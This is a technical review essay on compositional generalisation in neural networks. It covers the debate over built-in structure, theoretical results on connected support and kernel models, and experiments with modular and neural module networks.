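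*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), by Brenden Lake and colleagues, starts from how little practice people need to learn a new task. One example is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. A DeepMind network trained on about 924 hours of play scored less than a tenth as well as a professional player who had practised for about two hours. Lake and colleagues infer that people begin with useful knowledge about objects, physical forces and other people's goals, and that they make new concepts out of old ones. The researchers propose giving machines similar knowledge and abilities.

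The comparison leaves out the player's earlier experience. Before those two hours began, the player already knew that falling into icy water is bad. This is a good reason to think a fast learner needs prior knowledge, but that knowledge could come from earlier training on other data instead of from a designer.

Anirudh Goyal and Yoshua Bengio argue for more general preferences in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020). They assume that the world contains mechanisms that recur in many situations, that each mechanism involves only a few variables, and that a change in circumstances usually affects only a few mechanisms. If so, a learner with separate modules and sparse connections between them could adapt by changing one module and keeping the rest. Putting on sunglasses, for example, changes every pixel a person sees but only one fact about the situation. However,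 the network receives only the pixels, so it has to work out such facts from them.

Du and Kaelbling (2024), in *Compositional Generative Modeling*, make the case for several small models instead of one large one. To learn how often every combination of four variables occurs, when each has K possible values, a single model needs an amount of data that grows with K⁴. If two of the variables are independent of everything else, three small models can learn

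p(A) × p(B) × p(C, D)

For K = 10, the single model must learn 10,000 combinations, while the small models must learn 10 + 10 + 100 = 120 values in total. The small models can also cover combinations absent from the data, as long as the data includes the same pair of values for C and D.

This saving requires knowing which variables are independent. Du and Kaelbling admit this limitation but argue that training can sometimes discover the components, and that a slightly wrong division can still help when data are scarce.

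In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose "societies" of small language models, each an expert in one field with an explicit store of that field's concepts and rules. An orchestrator model would, for example, split a question about a new drug into legal and biochemical parts, send each to the right expert and combine the answers. They argue that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, which already have precise abstractions, and that specialised models would use far less energy.

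The energy argument could hold whether or not the models generalise better. The hardest part of generalising falls to the orchestrator, which must identify how an unfamiliar question breaks into parts and how the answers affect each other. If a drug's legal risk depends on a side effect in one group of patients, two experts working separately could both miss it. Belova and colleagues themselves note that modular networks have an advantage when their divisions match the structure of the task.

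### The case for leaving it to learning

The best-known argument against built-in structure is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argues that systems with a lot of built-in human knowledge do well at first but then stop improving, while general methods of search and learning keep improving as computing power gets cheaper. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concludes that researchers should build in methods for discovering structure rather than the structure that people have already discovered.

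The history is strong evidence for tasks where data are plentiful, such as Go, where a program can play itself millions of times. It is weaker evidence for tasks such as diagnosing a rare disease, where cheaper computing does not provide more cases to learn from. Sutton also acknowledges that the winning methods in computer vision use convolution, which a designer has to build in. His examples count against building in detailed knowledge of a subject more than against building in any structure.

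Designers can also choose the wrong parts. Suppose half of a collection's pictures show fish in water and half show camels on sand. If a designer builds one model for the animal and another for the background, and treats them as independent, each of the four combinations gets a probability of ¼, so half the pictures the system produces show fish on sand or camels in water. More examples would not correct this. The same assumption would help with coloured shapes, where it would let a system draw a blue square after seeing only red squares and blue circles. The data alone may not show whether a missing combination is impossible or just absent from the collection, so whether the system produces it depends on what the designer assumed.

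Another objection is that many human concepts have no clean parts to build in. Russin and colleagues recount that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle followed Ludwig Wittgenstein in holding that meaning depends on use. Ryle thought it hopeless to look for a single contribution that a word makes to every sentence. Smolensky similarly argued that a network might represent "coffee" differently depending on whether the coffee is in a can, on a tree or in a man.

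Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that inference needs stable meanings. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows only if "slower than" has the same meaning throughout. They also argued that context changes a word's meaning less than it seems to. A good book, a good rest and a good fight are good in different ways, but "good" could still mean that each satisfies the interest people usually take in things of that kind.

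Both sides have examples that support them, and they may be right about different words. "Slower than" is close to a mathematical relation. "Game" covers chess, football and a child throwing a ball at a wall, and it would be hard to give a designer a list of its components. A system for legal or everyday language would have to handle both kinds of word.

### Changes of mind

Several of the main researchers have changed their views, mostly towards thinking that training can produce more structure than they had expected. In 1990 Smolensky doubted that the learning methods of the time could find representations of linguistic structure, which was one of his reasons for designing such representations himself. In August 2026 he and his co-authors reported that ordinary networks, including seven large language models, had developed representations that closely approximate tensor products. McCoy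 and colleagues still think symbolic structure is important for intelligent behaviour, but they now think networks can acquire it without having it built in.

Lake's position has also changed since his papers on Frostbite and SCAN. In 2023, he and Marco Baroni reported that a standard transformer could generalise systematically after practising on many artificial tasks. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), which he wrote with Thomas Griffiths and others, argues that networks can now combine ideas and learn quickly, two abilities that had been among the best evidence for symbols in the human mind. But it notes that these networks usually learn from data that symbolic systems produced, such as language and computer code. The networks may therefore have learned from the data some of the structure that their designers left out.

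In 2015 Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton called for new methods to replace the rule-based manipulation of symbols. By 2018 Bengio wanted to extend deep learning to reasoning and causality, and Marcus welcomed this as a shift towards his own view. Bengio and Goyal then wrote their 2020 paper.

Marcus and Sutton have changed their views less. In 2025 Marcus was still arguing for hybrids, which he said included language models that write and run code. Sutton surprised many readers of his essay in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that large language models are partly a way of building in human knowledge, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

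### How much to build in

Every learner needs an inductive bias, because examples alone don't determine which rule to follow, just as 2, 4, 8 doesn't determine the next number. The dispute is therefore about how specific the bias should be. A designer could give a network a preference for smooth functions, which is almost always reasonable. A stronger assumption is that the same operation applies at every position, as in a convolutional network or the repaired copying network. An even stronger one is that scenes consist of objects and relations, and a hand-written grammar of English is the most specific of all these. More specific assumptions reduce the number of examples needed if they are right, but do more damage if they are wrong. AM-Parser, for instance, handled deeply nested phrases perfectly but scored zero on a construction that its rules could not express.

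A suitable bias could also be the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. If training favours solutions that reuse what the network has already learned, the network might learn twenty word meanings and a rule before it memorises 100 separate sentences. Nobody would have to build symbols into it. We can't determine by argument alone whether ordinary training has such a preference, or how strong it is.

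### Three claims

People who say that ordinary networks "can't do compositionality" may be making any of three claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

The strongest claim for built-in structure is that ordinary networks cannot represent a compositional solution. A single working network would refute it, even one with parameters set by hand. The general claim is false because, as Chalmers notes, a network can implement a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a tape of any finite length. A narrower claim, that a network of fixed size cannot handle unlimited nesting, is more plausible. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that a Turing machine can get more tape without any change to its program, while adding memory to a network changes the network itself. A language model that writes out its intermediate steps comes closer to having a tape,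 because the text can grow while the parameters stay the same. To establish the narrower claim, researchers would need to prove that no setting of a given network's parameters solves the task.

A more modest claim is that such solutions exist but training does not find them. The early failures on SCAN support this claim only weakly, because a different training procedure might have succeeded. Csordás and colleagues, for example, got networks to succeed on the lexical cases in COGS by training them for longer. The best evidence against the claim would be an ordinary network that starts from random parameters, trains on data with known gaps and handles the missing combinations in most runs. Success in one run out of fifty would mean that training can find the solution but seldom does. High scores from commercial models are weaker evidence, because their training data may include the combinations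 being tested.

The third claim is that training needs too much data to find compositional solutions. Lake and colleagues' comparison with the Frostbite player supports this claim, and so does the copying network if its training set eventually includes odd numbers. Researchers could test it by measuring how the number of examples a network needs grows as the task gets larger. With four attributes, increasing the number of values for each from 10 to 20 doubles the parts, from 40 to 80, but multiplies the combinations by 16, from 10,000 to 160,000. If the network needs about twice as many examples, it is learning the parts, which counts against the claim. If it needs about 16 times as many, the claim looks right.

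A fair comparison with a structured model would also have to count the work of building in the structure, such as the hours experts spend writing rules or labelling sentences. How much data is too much depends on the application. A developer can collect another billion words of text fairly cheaply, but a hospital can't collect another million cases of a rare disease.

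## What would compositional structure buy in theory?

How many examples a learner needs depends partly on how the parts combine. The easiest case to analyse is addition. Suppose that a shop sells cushions in three colours and three shapes, and that each price is an amount for the colour plus an amount for the shape. A customer knows this rule but not the amounts, and has seen five of the nine prices:

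| | Circle | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 5 | ? |
| Green | ? | 8 | 13 |
| Blue | ? | ? | 15 |

A green triangle costs 13 − 8 = 5 more than a green square. The difference must be the same in every colour, so the red triangle costs 5 + 5 = 10. A green shape costs 8 − 5 = 3 more than a red one, so the green circle costs 3 + 3 = 6. A blue shape costs 15 − 13 = 2 more than a green one, so the blue circle costs 6 + 2 = 8 and the blue square costs 8 + 2 = 10.

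We can't work out the individual amounts from the prices. Red could be 2 and circle 1, or red 1 and circle 2, because taking 1 off every colour and adding it to every shape leaves all nine prices unchanged. This ambiguity doesn't affect the predicted prices, and it is why five prices are enough even though there are six unknown amounts.

Five prices in other places may not be enough:

| | Circle | Square | Triangle |
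|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 5 | ? |
| Green | 6 | 8 | ? |
| Blue | ? | ? | 15 |

Every colour and shape still appears, but blue and triangle appear only with each other. Blue could add 7 to the price and triangle 8, which makes the red triangle cost 10, or blue could add 10 and triangle 5, which makes it cost 7. Seeing the same five prices again would not help. A sixth price that pairs blue with another shape or triangle with another colour, such as the red triangle's, would determine all the others.

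Two known combinations are linked if they share a part. The data have connected support if every part appears and a chain of links leads from any known combination to any other. In the first table, a chain runs from the red circle through the red square, green square and green triangle to the blue triangle. In the second, no chain reaches the blue triangle. When each value in the table is a sum of two terms, one for each part, a learner can fill in the whole table if and only if the data have connected support.

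Even without it, a learner can fill in some cells. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) describes these as the weighted sums of known combinations whose weights add up to 1. In the first table, for example, the red triangle is the red square plus the green triangle minus the green square.

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "connected support" in *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally*, where they proved a similar result for modular networks. In their set-up, a student network learns from the outputs of a teacher network that mixes a few of its modules for each task. Suppose there are six modules, and the training tasks combine modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, or 5 and 6. The student can match the teacher perfectly on all of these and still fail when a task combines 1 and 6, because it may have arranged its neurons differently for modules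 1 to 3 than for modules 4 to 6. Adding training tasks that combine 3 and 4 connects the two groups, and the student can then handle any mixture.

The number of training tasks the student needs grows only in proportion to the number of modules, although each task must come with unlimited examples. The student also must not be too large, because if it has a spare module for every training task, it can fit each task separately and learn nothing about what the tasks share.

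Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, tested the effect of one missing link in the training facts. Small networks learned facts about which items the relations x, y and z connect, representing each item as a position and each relation as a movement. In these artificial worlds, z always had the same effect as x followed by y. At first, however, the facts about z involved different items from the facts about x and y, so the facts did not determine this law.

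Rydel then added one z fact that joined the two ends of a known x-then-y path. After 2,000 more passes through the data, networks with the extra fact got 77% to 100% of the unseen z facts right, depending on their depth. Copies that kept training on only the old facts got 3% to 11%. These networks had addition built in, so the experiment tests what the data can determine, not whether an ordinary network would learn to add.

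### Two combinations per value

With n colours and n shapes there are n² prices, and 2n − 1 well-placed ones are enough. For ten of each, that is 19 out of 100. The same arithmetic works for a network's internal representations if they have a linear factorisation, meaning that the vector for a combination is the sum of one vector for each part:

u(red triangle) = u(red) + u(triangle) = u(red square) + u(green triangle) − u(green square)

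*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) studies the reverse problem, in which a classifier receives the vector and has to name the colour and shape. It proves that if the representation factorises linearly, a classifier needs to see only two combinations for each value. With ten values per attribute, it can learn from 20 combinations and get the other 80 right. With 100 values, it needs 200 out of 10,000.

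The 20 combinations have to be connected through shared colours and shapes. Uselis and colleagues use a band along the diagonal of the table, where each colour appears with two neighbouring shapes. Five separate two-by-two blocks would also show every value twice, but they would not determine how the blocks relate to each other. The theorem also assumes that the vectors for the parts are as independent as they can be, which requires at least 2n − 1 dimensions. A representation of 1,000 numbers therefore cannot meet this assumption for thousands of colours and thousands of shapes.

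The theorem doesn't guarantee that a network will learn such a representation. Uselis and colleagues applied their two-combination method to CLIP and to DINOv2, an image model from Meta, and found accuracy above 90% on some attributes but much lower on others. The models' representations appear to be only partly linear.

### Parts that hide each other

The parts of a picture rarely just add up, because one object may cover another. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow for this by writing the process that produces the data as

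f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

In their main example, z₁ and z₂ describe the position, shape, size and colour of two simple figures. The component functions φ₁ and φ₂ draw each figure separately, and the composition function C lays one drawing over the other. A model with the same C that matches f perfectly on the training distribution P will also match it on a test distribution Q if four conditions hold:

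1. The functions are smooth enough. C and the component functions have derivatives, and C does not change arbitrarily fast.
2. The training data have compositional support. Every value of a part that occurs in the test also occurs in training, and vice versa: supp P(z_k) = supp Q(z_k) for every part k.
3. The training data have sufficient support. For every value of every part, there is a finite set P′ of training examples with that value for which rank Σ ∂C/∂φ_k = M, where the sum runs over P′.
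4. At one training point, the model's component functions give the same outputs as the true ones.

In the picture example, the M in the third condition is the number of values in one drawing, such as its pixels, and the derivative ∂C/∂φ_k measures how the final picture changes with each value. If the front figure covers part of the back one, the covered pixels have no effect on the picture, so that example contains no information about them. Other examples must show the same back figure with the front one elsewhere, until every pixel of the back figure has been visible at least once. The fourth condition stops the model from moving a constant from one part to another, as the customer could with colours and shapes.

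Wiedemer and colleagues tested the theorem with 100,000 pictures in which one figure varied while the other stayed at or near a standard form. They compared a compositional model, which had a separate drawing network for each figure and a built-in C, with a monolithic network of about the same size. They scored the models by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always producing the average picture. On combinations like those in training, the compositional model scored 0.957 and the monolithic one 0.948. Over all combinations, the compositional model scored 0.951 and the monolithic one −0.500. The monolithic network scored 0.931 when its training pictures covered all combinations, so it could draw them.

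Wiedemer and colleagues also broke the conditions on purpose. When some positions of a figure never appeared in training, errors rose in exactly those positions. When the figures always overlapped so much that parts of the back one stayed hidden, R² over all combinations fell to 0.589. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a version of C with transparent pixels violated the third condition whatever the training data and still scored 0.979.

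The theorem also requires the designer to know C. That is reasonable for overlapping objects or instruments playing together, but much less so for language, where how words combine is a large part of what a model has to learn. The models in the experiment also received exact descriptions of the figures as input, which a model starting from pixels would first have to work out.

### How the number of examples grows

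The reduction in data needed is larger with more attributes. Six attributes with ten values each give a million combinations, but if the price is still a sum of one term per attribute, 6 × 9 + 1 = 55 well-chosen prices determine all of them.

*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) makes a related argument for inputs that vary continuously. The dimension m of a task is the number of independent ways its input can vary. A learner that assumes only smoothness needs examples close to every possible input. If ten examples cover a line, covering m dimensions takes 10^m. In the paper's theory, the data a monolithic network needs also grows exponentially with m.

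They then suppose that the correct answer is a sum of k modules:

y(x) = (1/√k) × [y₁(U₁x) + … + y_k(U_kx)]

Each U_j reduces the m numbers in the input to b numbers, where b is small and fixed, and the module y_j uses only those. A network of the same form has to learn functions of b numbers, however large m is. In the analysis, the number of examples the network needs for a given error can depend on its number of parameters but not on m, the task's dimension.

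That constant comes from a simplified theory, which treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters and holds the number of parameters fixed. In the price list, every new attribute adds amounts to learn, so even an ideal learner needs more examples. But the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of attributes, which is still much better than exponential growth.

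Boopathy and colleagues tested the idea on sums of sine waves, with one module for each input dimension. Modular networks that started from random parameters did worse than monolithic ones, even though their layout matched the task. The researchers therefore added a step before training to find inputs for each module that let small weights fit the data. With this step, the modular networks needed the fewest examples, and their modules lined up with the true ones. The networks still needed more data as the dimension grew, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of training modular networks.

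In a harder, non-linear version with five inputs, the average test loss was 1.30 for monolithic networks, 0.56 for ordinary modular ones and 0.39 for modular ones with the extra step. The advantage over monolithic networks is clear, but the gap between the two modular versions is about the size of its standard error. In another task, the networks had to label several small photographs joined into one input. The networks with the extra step were again the most accurate, and also learned to label combinations of classes absent from training.

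Separate modules can also help far outside the training distribution. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes networks that learn functions of the form χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)]. In one example, the function is a bell-shaped surface, and ψ₁ and ψ₂ are quadratic. A network with a separate block for each input learned the two quadratics, up to a shift and rescaling, and generalised far beyond its training data.

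Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, prove a bound that does not depend on designed modules. Their index measures how consistently a network's internal representations respond when one part of an input is altered. If the index is at least M₀ on the training data, the extra loss on new combinations is at most proportional to 1 − M₀, apart from the ordinary gap between training and test data and statistical error. The bound is less useful if the constant of proportionality is large, because even a highly modular network could then do badly.

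### Rules that are not sums

Exclusive-or is a rule whose output is yes if exactly one of two conditions holds, and no otherwise. If yes is coded as +1 and no as −1, the output is −1 when neither condition holds and +1 when only one does. A model that fits these three cases by adding the separate effects of the conditions predicts 1 + 1 − (−1) = 3 when both hold. That is a strong yes, but the correct output is no.

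A more flexible model can memorise the fourth answer if it sees it in training. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) examines what happens when that answer is left out of training. It studies kernel models, which keep the representation of each input fixed and learn only the weights that turn it into an answer. Very wide neural networks can behave in much the same way. The representations were compositional in that the similarity of two inputs depended only on how many parts they shared.

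Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that for a pair of parts seen in training, such a model computes

f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

The last term can store any correction for a training pair, so the model can fit any training data. For an unseen pair, this term is missing, so the model outputs f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

Suppose that Anna, Ben and Eva play for the red team and Carl and Dora for the blue team. The model receives two names and should give a positive number if they play for different teams and a negative number if they play for the same one. This is exclusive-or, with "plays for blue" as the condition for each player. Every training pair includes Eva:

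| Training pair | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Anna, Eva | negative |
| Eva, Ben | negative |
| Carl, Eva | positive |
| Eva, Dora | positive |

Anyone who knows that there are two teams can work out the rest. Anna and Ben are teammates, and so are Carl and Dora. But the model's answers to the new pairs must satisfy

f(Anna, Ben) + f(Carl, Dora) = f(Anna, Dora) + f(Carl, Ben)

because each side adds up the same four terms, f₁(Anna), f₁(Carl), f₂(Ben) and f₂(Dora). The left side should be negative and the right side positive, so at least one of the four answers is wrong. No amount of further training on other pairs can change that.

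The same limit applies to transitive equivalence, where a model should infer A = C from A = B and B = C. Lippl and Stachenfeld also tried randomly generated representations, which are compositional only on average. Models using them learned the training pairs but performed at chance on new pairs. A model could succeed if equivalent items already had similar representations, but it would then be relying on similarity, not composition.

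### Two failures on rules that are sums

Even when a sum can express the rule, training may not find the right one. The first failure that Lippl and Stachenfeld identify is a memorisation leak. Suppose that a model has to add two numbers between −4 and 4, and sees only pairs that include a 0. It could put everything it learns into f₁ and f₂. But gradient descent prefers small weights, and it achieves them by spreading the answer over all three terms, including the memorised f₁₂. On a new pair that term is missing, so the answer is too small by a factor of

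m = p × S / (1 + (p − 2) × S)

Here S is the share of the representation devoted to each single number, and the remaining 1 − 2S is devoted to the pair. The number of values the model has seen in every combination is p. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 0.67, and the model answers 3 + 4 with about 4.7. With p = 4, the answer improves to about 6.2. Only a representation with no share for the pair (S = 0.5) gives exactly 7.

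The second failure is learning a shortcut. In a simple game, a light points to the left or right card to show which one the player must obey, and each card means either "stop" or "go". Training leaves out all cases where the left card means "go" and the right card means "stop". If the remaining cases are equally common, a player who ignores the cards and answers "stop" when the light points left and "go" when it points right will be correct two-thirds of the time in training, but always wrong in the missing cases.

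A sum can express the intended rule here. One term covers the light with the left card and another covers the light with the right card, and both pairs appear in training. Whether a kernel model learned this solution depended on its representation, and each model got either all of the missing cases right or none. When training included more combinations, the shortcut became less accurate and a much wider range of models succeeded.

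Lippl and Stachenfeld found both failures in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers trained in the usual way on images. The networks' answers to new sums were too small, and a larger p generally reduced the error. In the version of the game with the most missing cases, the networks did worse than chance. But sums can solve all of these tasks, so the experiments don't show that deep networks share the limit on exclusive-or. A network that changes its representation during training might learn which team each player belongs to and use that as a part.

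### Unlimited depth

The results so far concern a fixed number of parts, but grammar sets no limit on how deeply phrases can nest. In *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, Wei (2026) examines what unlimited nesting would require of a transformer. The paper's two postulates are that a finite set of operations combines parts into wholes, and that generalisation is unbounded, so a system must be right about every expression these operations can build, at any depth.

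Some English sentences express logical formulas, such as "either both true and it is not the case that false or false". Computer scientists have known since 1987 that deciding whether a nested formula is true is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹. Circuits can solve NC¹ problems if their number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. A transformer has the same number of layers for every input. If it answers directly, it can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class for circuits with a fixed number of layers. Wei assumes, as most computer scientists do, that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. If so, no transformer that answers directly can be right about every such sentence, whatever its parameters.

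Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit on what a transformer can compute, but perhaps not on what it can learn. Wei relies on a 2026 theorem by Kraus and colleagues about transformers with a finite vocabulary and standard ways of encoding word positions. Under the theorem's model of learning, such a transformer can learn to generalise to ever longer inputs only if the problem is in TC⁰.

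This argument depends heavily on the postulate of unbounded generalisation. Wei defends it by pointing to tests such as SLOG, which includes sentences nested twelve levels deep, although hardly anyone would say one. SLOG is meant to test knowledge of the rule rather than the limits of human memory, and nothing in the rule limits nesting to twelve levels.

This is a fair account of what it means to know a rule, but it makes the theorem uninformative about any particular depth. For any maximum depth, there are finitely many formulas of this kind, and a large enough transformer could store all the answers. Wei accepts this and calls such a solution a "mirage". The theorem therefore can't explain why T5 and LLaMA scored zero on clauses nested five to twelve levels deep, because solutions for those depths exist and training did not produce them.

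Dividing a transformer into modules would not remove the limit either if the number of layers stayed the same. A system needs to repeat an operation for each level of nesting, as AM-Parser does with its hand-written rules. Wei argues that AM-Parser scores higher on SLOG because its learning task is easier, since people supplied the rules for computing meanings. A program with every rule written in would satisfy Wei's definition perfectly without learning anything. The theorem by Kraus and colleagues does not cover a network that repeats its internal computation on vectors instead of written words, so that remains an open possibility.

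### When the parts match

According to the theorems, a model can learn from far fewer examples if the world has the parts they assume and the model has matching ones. A customer who knows that each cushion's price is a colour amount plus a shape amount can work out a list of 10,000 prices from 199 well-chosen ones. If the shop charges extra for one blue circle, the customer will get that price wrong until they see it. A few such exceptions make little difference, but if most prices depend on the particular combination of colour and shape, the customer has to look up most of the list, and knowing the rule helps very little.

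None of this shows that a designer has to supply the matching parts. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) reports that ordinary networks can also learn to generalise this way when both the data and the model are large enough.

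## Do networks with built-in modules generalise better?

The designer of a modular network has to choose the modules and how they connect, and training then has to make each module do its intended job. In experiments, modules have often helped a lot when people solved both problems in advance, but much less when they were left to training.

### Assembling modules to fit a question

A neural module network builds a new network for each question from a set of smaller networks, called modules. In the original version, a program parses the question's grammar, picks a module for each part and connects the modules to match the parse. For "Is the A left of the B?", one module can locate the A in the picture, another can locate the B, and a third can compare their positions. The modules train together on the correct answers to whole questions, so the training data doesn't need to label where the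 A is.

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tested this design on pictures of five scattered letters and digits. Each question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 characters and four relations, there are 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, the training questions paired each first character with only one second character. The networks therefore trained on 144 questions and had to answer the other 4,896. The million training examples gave them plenty of practice but little variety in the questions.

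The network with the tree layout described above got almost every new question right. MAC and FiLM, two networks without this layout, got 14% and 35% of the new questions wrong on average, while guessing would get 50% wrong. Both were almost perfect when training included all the questions.

The researchers then connected the same three modules in a chain, so that the picture went through the module for "A", then the one for "B", then the one for "left of". This network did barely better than guessing on new questions, and worse than MAC and FiLM, although it too could learn all the questions when it trained on them. A likely reason is that the module for "B" now works on the output of the module for "A", rather than directly on the picture as it does in the tree. If the two characters always appear together in training, the module for "B" can learn a response that works only for that pair.

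Choosing the tree required knowledge of the task, so Bahdanau and colleagues also had the network learn which of the two layouts to use. It began with some probability of using the tree, which training then adjusted. They tried two kinds of module, one in which the word in the question sets all the module's weights and one in which the word only rescales the activity of shared filters.

| Starting probability of the tree | Errors, word sets all weights | Errors, word rescales shared filters |
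|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.9% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Networks that started with a 10% chance of choosing the tree layout stayed close to the chain. Those that started at 50% did well, though with one kind of module they never settled on the tree. A harder task would have a huge number of possible layouts, so a network would be very lucky to start with even a 10% chance of choosing the right one.

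Another experiment fixed the tree but let training decide which word each module used. Errors averaged 27% with one partner per character. With two, nine out of ten runs were almost perfect, compared with one in ten for MAC. The modular design still needed some variety in the data, but less than MAC did.

### How finely to divide the work

The tree's success also depended on the pictures. Each picture showed five characters, so two characters could appear together even if no training question compared them. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, instead showed only the two characters in the question. Accuracy on new pairs fell from nearly 100% to between 84% and 89%, even with the correct layout. The modules apparently depended on features that the image encoder, an earlier part of the network, had learned from a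 narrower range of pictures.

D'Amario and colleagues varied how finely they divided each stage of the network into modules. They used handwritten digits that varied in colour, size and brightness, and asked questions such as whether a digit was red. A network could have one image encoder for all questions, one for each group of questions (such as those about colour), or one for each value, such as red. Encoders for groups generalised best to new combinations, in some cases by about 15 percentage points. In the two tasks where the researchers tried it, training on ten times as many pictures did not raise accuracy on new combinations, so a shortage of examples does not fully explain why the finest division did worse.

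One possible explanation is that an encoder used only for questions about red can learn to recognise the few digits that were red in training instead of the colour itself. An encoder for all colours has to tell red from blue and green across many digits, which makes that shortcut less useful. An encoder for every question is not specialised enough, because it uses the same features for colour and digit.

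CLEVR-CoGenT tests networks on three-dimensional scenes in which cubes and cylinders swap colours between training and testing. Group encoders raised accuracy on the swapped scenes from 73.2% to 77.3%, but lowered it on ordinary test scenes from 98.0% to 94.4%. The effect also depended on the question. Accuracy rose from 40% to 52% when the network had to name an object's shape, but fell from 89% to 79% when it had to say whether two shapes were the same. The researchers supplied the correct layout for every question, so these results don't show how well a network could find the layout itself.

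### Modules and extra data

Modular systems often come with extra training data or labels, which makes it hard to tell what the modules contribute. Ruis and Lake (2022), in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, measured the effects of modularity and data augmentation separately on gSCAN, a version of SCAN in which an agent carries out commands on a grid. They tested commands with adverbs, which can change a whole sequence of actions. For example, to walk "while spinning", the agent must turn in a full circle before each move.

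The system has four modules. One locates the agent and the target, one plans a route, one decides whether to push or pull, and one rewrites the plan to suit the adverb. The researchers trained each module separately, using correct inputs and outputs from a program they had written. The program also generated 150 new adverbs as extra training data.

| Test | Ordinary network | Modules only | Extra adverbs only | Both |
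|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cautiously", after five examples | 1% | 11% | 76% | 80% |
| "Pull while spinning", after "push" and "walk while spinning" | 19% | 26% | 25% | 77% |

The best earlier systems had scored about 10% and 34%, so the gains were roughly 70 and 40 points. On "cautiously", nearly all of the gain came from the extra data, and much of it came from a single invented adverb that made the agent look right and then left before each move. "Cautiously" makes the agent look left and then right, so this is closer to copying a similar example than to recombining parts. On "pull while spinning", neither modules nor data helped much alone, which is better evidence for modules. But results varied a lot between the five training runs, with a standard deviation of 27 points.

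The modules didn't solve the rest of gSCAN. When the target lay in a direction the agent never had to travel during training, every version scored zero. On commands about yellow squares, the modular system scored 60%, while a rival system scored over 99%.

### A separate first layer for each attribute

Modules can also be small. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) modified ResNet-18, a standard image network, to give each attribute, such as shape or colour, its own first layer and output layer. All attributes share the layers in between, which process each attribute's signal separately. A mistake about colour during training therefore never changes the first layer for shape.

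Networks with separate first layers for each attribute were 23.4 percentage points more accurate on new combinations than the ordinary ResNet-18, averaged over six sets of pictures, and had 6% to 16% more parameters. The gain was 55 points on I-RAVEN, a set of geometric figures, and 10 on Cars3D, which shows cars from different angles. Completely separate networks for each attribute usually did even better but needed 300% to 600% more parameters. On MPI3D, which shows simple objects on a robot arm, the ordinary network scored 42%, the one with separate first layers 54%, and the fully separate networks 71%.

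The ordinary network trained on the same labels, so extra information can't explain the gain. The new design has only slightly more parameters than the ordinary one, but with six attributes it needs several times as much computation, because the shared layers have to run once for each attribute.

The design also needs a label for every attribute in every training picture, and even with these labels the modules may not be independent. If most training squares are red, the first layer for shape can still use redness as a cue. Camposampiero and colleagues say that their design encourages attributes to stay separate but does not ensure it.

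### Modules that compete for input

In all these designs, people decided in advance which module would handle what, whereas recurrent independent mechanisms leave that to training. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues designed them in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019) for inputs that unfold over time, such as video. These inputs can involve processes that are mostly independent but sometimes interact, like the motion of two balls that occasionally collide. In an ordinary recurrent network, every part of the memory is connected to every other part, so training would have to set 80% of the connections to exactly zero to keep five independent processes separate.

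The network has several modules, each with its own parameters and its own memory, called its state. At each moment it goes through four steps:

1. Each module compares its state with the current input and with a blank input, and divides its attention between them.
2. The modules that give the least attention to the blank input become active. The designer fixes how many.
3. Each active module updates its state from the input. The others keep their states unchanged.
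4. Each active module reads information from the states of all the modules, including inactive ones.

If three modules give 90%, 60% and 20% of their attention to the input and only two can be active, the first two update. Ideally, a different module would learn to follow each ball, and the modules would exchange information mainly when the balls collide.

Goyal and colleagues reported that modules specialised and that the networks generalised better when some features of the environment changed after training. However, *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier research in which the modules in these networks became dependent on each other and worked reliably only in the combinations used in training. This removes much of the benefit of having modules, because they can't be reliably reused in new combinations.

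### Why modules fail to specialise

Suppose that two modules produce outputs y₁ and y₂, and a router, a small network that decides how much to use each module, combines them as

y = p₁ × y₁ + p₂ × y₂

Gradient descent multiplies the correction to each module's output by that module's share. If the shares start at 0.6 and 0.4, the first module gets corrections 1.5 times as large. It may then improve faster, which leads the router to use it even more. In the extreme case, called collapse, the router uses only one module and the other never learns anything. The training loss doesn't penalise collapse if one module is large enough to do the whole job.

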